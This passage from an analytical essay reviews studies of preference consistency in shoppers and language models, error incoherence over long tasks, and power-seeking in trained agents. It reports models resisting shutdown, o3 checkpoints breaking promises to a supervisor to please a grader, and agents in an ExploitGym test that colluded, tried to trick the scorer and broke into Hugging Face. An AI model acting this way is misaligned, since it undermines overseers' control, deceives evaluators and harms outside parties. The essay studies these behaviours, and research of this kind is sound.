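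Some of these contradictions may come from errors in the recorded prices. The records contain shelf prices, but about 14% of purchases were made at other prices, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large a money pump such errors could create for a perfectly consistent household, and found that the errors could explain every pump in the data. Their test is deliberately lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

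They also simulated households that divided the same budgets among products at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households contradicted themselves, so by this count random choice is far more consistent than people. This is probably because a shopper who always spends the same share of the budget on each product maximizes a utility function. Random shares spread over many products come close to this on average, whereas a real household buys a few brands and switches between them. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, unless random choice would score much lower on the same budgets.

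An experiment can avoid this problem by offering only two goods at widely varying prices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided tokens between a red account and a blue one at an exchange rate that a computer drew at random.

Suppose that one round allows up to 100 tokens in the red account or 50 in the blue, or any mixture in between, and another round reverses these limits. Someone who picks a mixture at random each time has a one-in-nine chance of contradicting themselves, by putting more tokens in the account with the lower limit in both rounds. Many of the 300 pairs among the 25 rounds are less likely to expose a contradiction, but a person who chose at random throughout would almost certainly contradict themselves at least once.

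The participants' scores varied widely. Among people with similar incomes, education and families, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues report that this figure changed little when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality. Silverman (2015), one of the four researchers, analyzed data on 1,182 people and called wealth a relatively strong test of the score because it reflects innumerable financial decisions with many kinds of trade-off.

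The score probably reflects general care or skill in making decisions, which also helps people manage money. It doesn't measure a wish to be rich, since a consistent spender and a consistent saver can both score 1. The study doesn't establish that making someone more consistent would make them wealthier.

### What language models say they prefer

Most consistency tests of language models concern stated preferences. A model reads two options and names one, and nothing further happens.

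Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with public weights on four sets of 50 items. They asked each model to choose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two US cities, the longer-lived of two isotopes, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They gave each model every pair repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings.

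If a model has one ranking and adds the same amount of random noise to every item, then when it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks, and every model broke this rule on every task by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

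Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and switch between them from one answer to the next. A statistical model with up to five rankings generally predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to at least as well as one with a single ranking, and the gains were largest on isotopes and the runaway car. The rankings differed on facts as well as values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, which together account for 41% of its answers, put it third.

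The evidence for several rankings is good but incomplete. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking, yet the model broke the rule, so something other than several rankings must have caused those violations.

One candidate explanation is noise that differs between items. Suppose a model always estimates the populations of two cities at 3 million and 2 million, but its estimate for a third city varies around 1 million with a standard deviation of 2 million. It always ranks the first city above the second, but ranks the first above the third only 84% of the time. This breaks the rule even though there is a single underlying ranking. But this kind of noise can't explain the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because it never makes the most frequent choices form a cycle.

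### Noise and cycles need different remedies

A trader can exploit both a noisy agent and one with circular preferences, but a remedy for noise can make circular preferences worse.

Suppose a robot ranks red batteries above blue and blue above green, but makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. A trader can get it to swap red for green, green for blue, and blue back to red only if it makes one mistake followed by two correct choices, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. If the robot judges each swap nine times and follows the majority, the probability falls to 8%, and more judgments would bring it close to zero.

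If the robot's preferences really are circular and it follows them 70% of the time, the probability that it makes all three choices in the losing cycle is 0.7³, or 34%. Following the majority of nine judgments for each choice raises this to 73%, because voting makes the robot act on its preferences more reliably. Its developers would do better to change one of the preferences or limit its spending.

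A robot with several conflicting rankings needs a different remedy, which is to keep one ranking for a whole conversation. No trader can then pump it within that conversation. If it instead draws one of three conflicting rankings afresh for each swap, its usual choices can form a circle, like the votes of the board with Alice, Bob and Carol. Echenique and colleagues make the same point about a shopper who switches between two utility functions. Andrews suggests fixing a role or persona for each batch of questions and testing whether the answers within the batch are consistent.

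### Whether larger models are more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more consistency across a wider range of subjects. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in 25% of all sets of three outcomes. The share measured in actual models fell sharply as they became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

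Even so, 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three. If 1% of these are circular, there are about 207,000 circular sets, and a trader needs to find only one to exploit the model. A low rate shows that a utility function summarizes the model's answers well, but not that the model is safe from exploitation.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted such a function to each model, allowing for noise, and it predicted new answers more accurately for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings, larger models' utilities for the starting points were closer to what the chances of reaching each ending would justify. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones.

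These results are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues. Many of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in appeal, which makes them easy to rank, while sets of 50 jokes or 50 isotopes contain many pairs that are hard to rank. Chawla and colleagues also counted failures milder than circular preferences. The trend with model size isn't uniform in their data either. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the runaway car, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. On jokes, the newer model needed about three rankings and the older model needed one.

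#### Changing the question

A model can answer one kind of question consistently and still change its answer when the question is presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always names the first option counts as indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to find out what the model values, but it hides that a trader could lead such a model through any series of swaps by listing first the option the trader wants it to choose.

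*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this weakness by treating a model's score for each possible one-word answer as the model's utility for that answer. The models' choices were fairly coherent about economic content, but they also depended on economically irrelevant features of the menu. Chawla and colleagues cite similar findings about models that judge other models' work, including a study by Xu and colleagues in which the final ranking depended on which system the judge used as the baseline.

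Asking a model directly about its preferences can also give different results from inferring them from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many separate comparisons that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

An agent's preferences can also reverse as time passes, even if they are perfectly transitive on any one day, so a test on a single day can miss the inconsistency. GPT-4o's answers about delayed payments closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value for some constant k. If k is 0.2, an agent that discounts this way prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, which it values at $958. But when both payments are a year further off, it values them at $294 and $319 and prefers the larger. A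 trader could charge it to switch from the smaller payment to the larger now, and charge it again a year later to switch back.

### From stated preferences to choices

Households lose money when they choose badly, but none of the language models in these studies had anything to lose. The results therefore don't establish how consistently the models would choose if they had something to lose.

Free-form questions are slightly closer to real decisions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models, for example, which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether each model named the one with the highest utility according to its earlier comparisons. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance when there are many paintings, but a large share of answers still didn't match the fitted utilities.

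Mazeika and colleagues mention several earlier experiments that gave language models small budgets to divide, including one by Chen and colleagues from 2023, in which the models' choices looked rational. They point out that these experiments covered only a handful of narrow problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the analogy between shopping and language models is loose, because researchers have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the basket of goods. It also reports that no study has run the standard tests of revealed preference on models trained with several newer methods for learning from human preferences.

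*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves open whether the preferences it measured persist when a model reasons before answering. This matters for any model that manages money, since it would usually reason at length and might then choose differently.

### Consistency over long tasks

An agent that works for hours also needs to keep its actions directed at the same result. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this by asking whether a model that repeatedly fails a task does so in the same way each time.

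They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if the mistakes have no pattern.

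The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about how an AI system should behave, for example when someone wants to disconnect it. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by summer 2025.

#### Length, difficulty and size

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning or more actions than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, but similar accuracy.

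This comparison controls for question difficulty but doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistent mistakes. For some questions, it may be that short arguments can support only one wrong answer, while long arguments can support several.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

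Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so the networks seemed to learn where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Telling a model to think for longer improved its accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. As with the noisy robot's nine judgments, averaging can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. An agent acting in the world also can't usually take an action 30 times and average the results.

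#### What the share leaves out

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The online critic RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

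The programming results can be checked for this problem algebraically. If a model passes a given test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes it 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1. On any single test, a better model therefore looks more incoherent, until it is perfect.

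Over many tests, the measure also depends on whether failures are concentrated in particular tests. Among models that pass half of all tests on average, one that always fails the same half scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5. Comparing long and short runs with similar accuracy is therefore more informative than comparing models of different ability.

RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments on size, errors became more consistent or stayed the same, and that bias in a small network that can't follow a path reflects a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. In response, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, another researcher on the project, revised their online summary to clarify that the measure is separate from how often a model fails and how consistent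 its successful runs are.

I think the result about length holds despite these objections, but the prediction about future systems is much weaker. If an agent pursued a wrong goal in every run, its errors would count as bias, as long as the tests gave it a reason to reveal the goal. A schemer that behaves well whenever it is tested would add nothing to the measured error. Even an agent whose mistakes are entirely random can complete a long plan to gain power if it makes few enough of them.

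### Why the scores don't transfer

An agent can score high on one of these measurements and low on another. A model might rank 500 outcomes without any circular preferences and still lose track of a programming task after 200 steps, because ranking requires one judgment at a time and the task requires a long chain of them. The robot with circular preferences among batteries can still do its job in the loading bay perfectly for years.

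A model may also have consistent preferences that don't affect its actions. Its answers to questions about what it prefers may reflect what people have written about preferences, while training on programming tasks determines what it does with a computer. In the Dutch experiment, consistency in a short game was correlated with success in real life. To find out whether the same is true of language models, researchers would have to question a model about its preferences, give it a budget it could lose, follow it through long tasks, and compare the three results.

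Comparing what models say with what they do is especially important for shutdown, because a model that consistently says it would rather stay on might accept shutdown in the middle of a task, and one that says it doesn't mind might work around the off switch to finish.

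## Tests and records of power-seeking in trained AI agents

Researchers can test whether a model accepts shutdown by giving it a task and trying to switch it off halfway through. The results are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what a language model is trying to achieve or how well it could do. In a small enough environment, we know both the goal and the best possible performance, and can calculate how a learner's behaviour changes as it improves.

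### Candy, chocolate or a hug

Turner worked through a case in which an agent learns by trial and error which of three actions to take. One leads to candy, one to chocolate and one to a hug. One of these outcomes earns a reward of 1, and the other two earn nothing. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value and revises it each time the agent tries that action. All three estimates start at −100. The first action the agent tries therefore ends up with a higher estimate than the other two, even if it earned nothing, and the agent repeats it unless it happens to explore.

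Suppose the agent explores on 10% of its steps by picking one of the three actions at random, and uses the latest reward from an action as its estimate. The chance that it still hasn't tried the best action after n steps is

(2/3) × (1 − 0.1/3)ⁿ⁻¹.

Once it has tried that action, it has learned the optimal policy. The table gives its chance of ending up with candy or chocolate instead of the hug.

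| Steps of training | Learns the best action | Sweets, if a sweet earns the reward | Sweets, if the hug earns the reward | Average over the three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 49% | 67% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 2% | 67% |

The average stays at two thirds however well the agent learns, as it did for Pac-Man under different decision rules. At first, the agent favours sweets whichever outcome earns the reward. From the tenth step on, it favours the hug when the hug earns the reward, so the count becomes two to one for sweets, as it is for a perfect agent.

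This works because all three outcomes are equally easy to find. Turner also considers a world with a trillion actions, where two lead to chocolate and the rest are split evenly between candy and the hug. Like the ignorant agent at the fork, this agent almost certainly misses the two rare actions. If chocolate earns the reward, the agent ends up with candy or the hug with nearly equal probability, so its chance of getting sweets after 100 steps, averaged over the three rewards, is only one half.

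In some environments, better learning should strengthen the tendency to gather resources. Turner's example is the video game Minecraft, with a reward for reaching a particular part of the map. Within a million blocks of the starting point, 99% of the area is more than 100,000 blocks away. A poor player would wander near the start whatever the reward. Turner expects that a good player would usually begin by taming a horse and heading for the Nether, a region where each block travelled counts for eight in the ordinary world. Nobody had run this experiment when Turner described it, but it would be straightforward to move the reward, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

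### An off switch in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested language models as they worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a question would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines the experiment, accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models may well be evidence against widespread resistance.

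This test would count a model as resisting shutdown if it kept answering for any of three reasons. It might have been pursuing a high score, which shutdown would have prevented; this explanation is the closest to the power-seeking theorems. It might have put its original task ahead of the warning, which told it that a shutdown was coming but didn't order it to allow one. Or it might have imitated training data, such as a story about a machine that refuses to be switched off or a programmer's advice on keeping a process running.

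We could test whether a model resists shutdown to protect its score by varying how much of the score it would lose. Suppose a model must answer ten equally weighted questions. It would lose up to 80% of its score if shut down after the second question, and at most 10% if shut down after the ninth. A model that accepts losses of up to 20% could allow the later shutdown but not the earlier one. If it resisted equally often in both cases, and just as often when its answers weren't scored, then protecting its score would poorly explain the resistance. Giving the model a clear order to allow shutdown would distinguish disobedience from a reasonable misreading of the task.

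*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also argues that if some current models resist shutdown in some situations, some future ones probably will too, unless developers intervene. Concluding that they will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe is a much bigger step. A model finishing a quiz after a confusing warning is weak evidence of what it would do if people clearly explained that they were switching it off to prevent a disaster. The paper also suggests that resisting shutdown may not always be undesirable.

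### Following the grader

Whether a model would resist to get a higher score depends on whether training has made it care about scores, which Turner and gwern disagreed about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, which excludes a model that has only learned well-rewarded habits.

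The researchers used checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing tasks. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

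| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies had the same task and instructions, so an ambiguous instruction can't explain the difference between them. The researchers put the grader's preferences in documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt, or recognize the test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

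The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before training on any documents. Training it on documents that described the grader as rewarding completion therefore changed little, while documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty changed a great deal. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower the rate in both conditions. The gap between the copies trained on each set is better evidence of reward-seeking than the 87% alone, since a model could break promises that often for reasons unrelated to a grader.

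Another possibility is that later checkpoints defer more to any authority they read about. The researchers tested this with trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, and averaged the results over 14 programming evaluations. Later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or developers, though how strongly depended on the evaluation. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two other authorities.

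Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

It is unclear how general these results are. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate them on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It differs from o3 in too many ways for this to show which part of o3's training mattered, but the result means that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

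The o3 results suggest that training can make a model more like the idealized agent in one respect, by making its choices depend on what it thinks earns reward. They don't measure how close the model comes to the highest possible reward, so they don't establish that it is ε-optimal for any useful ε. They also don't imply that it will resist shutdown, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to accept the off switch if it expects its grader to reward that, and a reason to keep going if it expects the grader to reward only finished work. The two-copy method could test this by giving the copies opposite beliefs about how the grader scores a shutdown.

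Højmark and colleagues worry most about situations where the grader is absent, flawed or no longer able to affect the model. Good behaviour that depended on the grader's approval might then stop. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals, because the two look the same as long as someone is grading them.

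### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts at a task, a model thinks about what the grader will check. These attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others 40%. In a simple form of selection, each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success rate. The share that involves thinking about the grader then rises in one round from 1% to

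0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 1.98%.

The odds of this kind of attempt double every round, so it makes up more than half of all attempts after seven rounds. If it had started at one in a million, passing half would have taken 20 rounds. If it had never occurred, selection alone could not have produced it.

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this process more generally. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. In the example, this is 0.00396/0.404, or 0.98 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small policy whose actions can all be listed, and then to small language models. With the reward function held fixed, how the trait changed in the small policy depended on how common it was at the start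 and how closely it was associated with whatever earned reward.

This doesn't explain why training should favor thinking about the grader over simply getting better at the task. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to argue that varied training could be the reason. In the toy model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches can eventually achieve a perfect score. The more often the agent uses an approach, the faster it improves at it. In a single environment, training can favor reward-seeking if it starts out more successful and the direct approach doesn't improve too quickly, or if both start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves much faster.

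When an agent trains in many environments, practice in one can also improve an approach it uses in another. Suppose that skill at anticipating graders carries over between environments at 10% of its full effect, and a trick for a particular kind of task at 1%. If these effects add up, practising in 100 other environments makes skill at anticipating graders improve 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would in one environment alone, while the trick improves only twice as fast. So even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, training in enough environments can make it dominate.

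This conclusion requires reward-seeking to be more successful on average at the start, and to carry over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The essay's author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at the task directly never helps the reward-seeking approach. A commenter added that thinking about the grader takes effort, so a model that needs the direct skill anyway may do better to develop it further. The commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore mostly favour ordinary general skills.

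The essay notes that one could analyse power-seeking the same way. If gathering resources or access is rewarded in enough training environments, a model could acquire a general habit of doing it. This mechanism would differ from the one in the power-seeking theorems, which depends on how many goals make power useful. Here the habit spreads because it earned reward during training, and the model might keep it even when it no longer serves any goal.

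To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure these pressures in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring them and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to identify which pressures make undesirable traits more common, so that developers can change the cause instead of only correcting the behaviour afterwards.

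### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents have also sought unauthorized access outside experiments designed to look for it. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

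The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents given such tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting credentials or computing resources that the group could share.

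For most of these agents, access was a means to a passing score. The instructions said which approach to use and warned that any other would fail, so ambiguity doesn't explain the cheating. The agents also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. However, once agents were exchanging messages, they sent one another requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

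That 90% covers only agents that had already found the message board, often while looking for ways to cheat, and had joined a group that was doing the same, so it doesn't estimate how often AI agents in general would do such a thing. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more. Even that figure would apply only to this test and these models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

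METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the more than 1,000 long transcripts, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. The broad course of events is better established than the individual anecdotes or exact percentages.

In the attack, hundreds of agents with different tasks adopted the same means, as instrumental convergence would predict. But they all expected the same kind of scorer to judge them, so it isn't surprising that they all tried to learn how it worked. Their goals were far from a random draw, and this single episode can't show what the agents would have done with permuted goals. We would need controlled repetitions to find out whether agents stop seeking access when their tasks become solvable, or when access no longer helps them.

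The agents may instead have been repeating habits that had earned reward in training. OpenAI has reported that agents used unauthorized message boards in training from May onwards. METR did not investigate those earlier events or how the behaviour arose, so its findings can't show whether the agents worked out for themselves that access was useful or had learned to seek it.

Working together also made the agents less vulnerable to their own mistakes. A group needs only one member to get past each obstacle and tell the others. If 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of getting past an obstacle, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will succeed. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, although its members sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. So an error rate that would stop a single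 agent from gaining power may not stop a large group of copies.

Some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to collect information for the others. Recruiters often looked for agents that had little budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. An agent in that position has little to lose by stopping, so this is compatible with the calculation that continuing to run matters only while success is still possible, but not with the simpler prediction that goal-directed agents will always try to keep running. The agents also seemed inclined to help their peers, which the theorems about a single agent and its own reward don't cover.

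The attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes. Within four hours, the group had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they thought the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR found that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting those answers. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face produced little that would have helped. An agent with the same goal and accurate beliefs about the scorer would have submitted its answers and stopped, so in this case being further from optimal made the agents seek more access.
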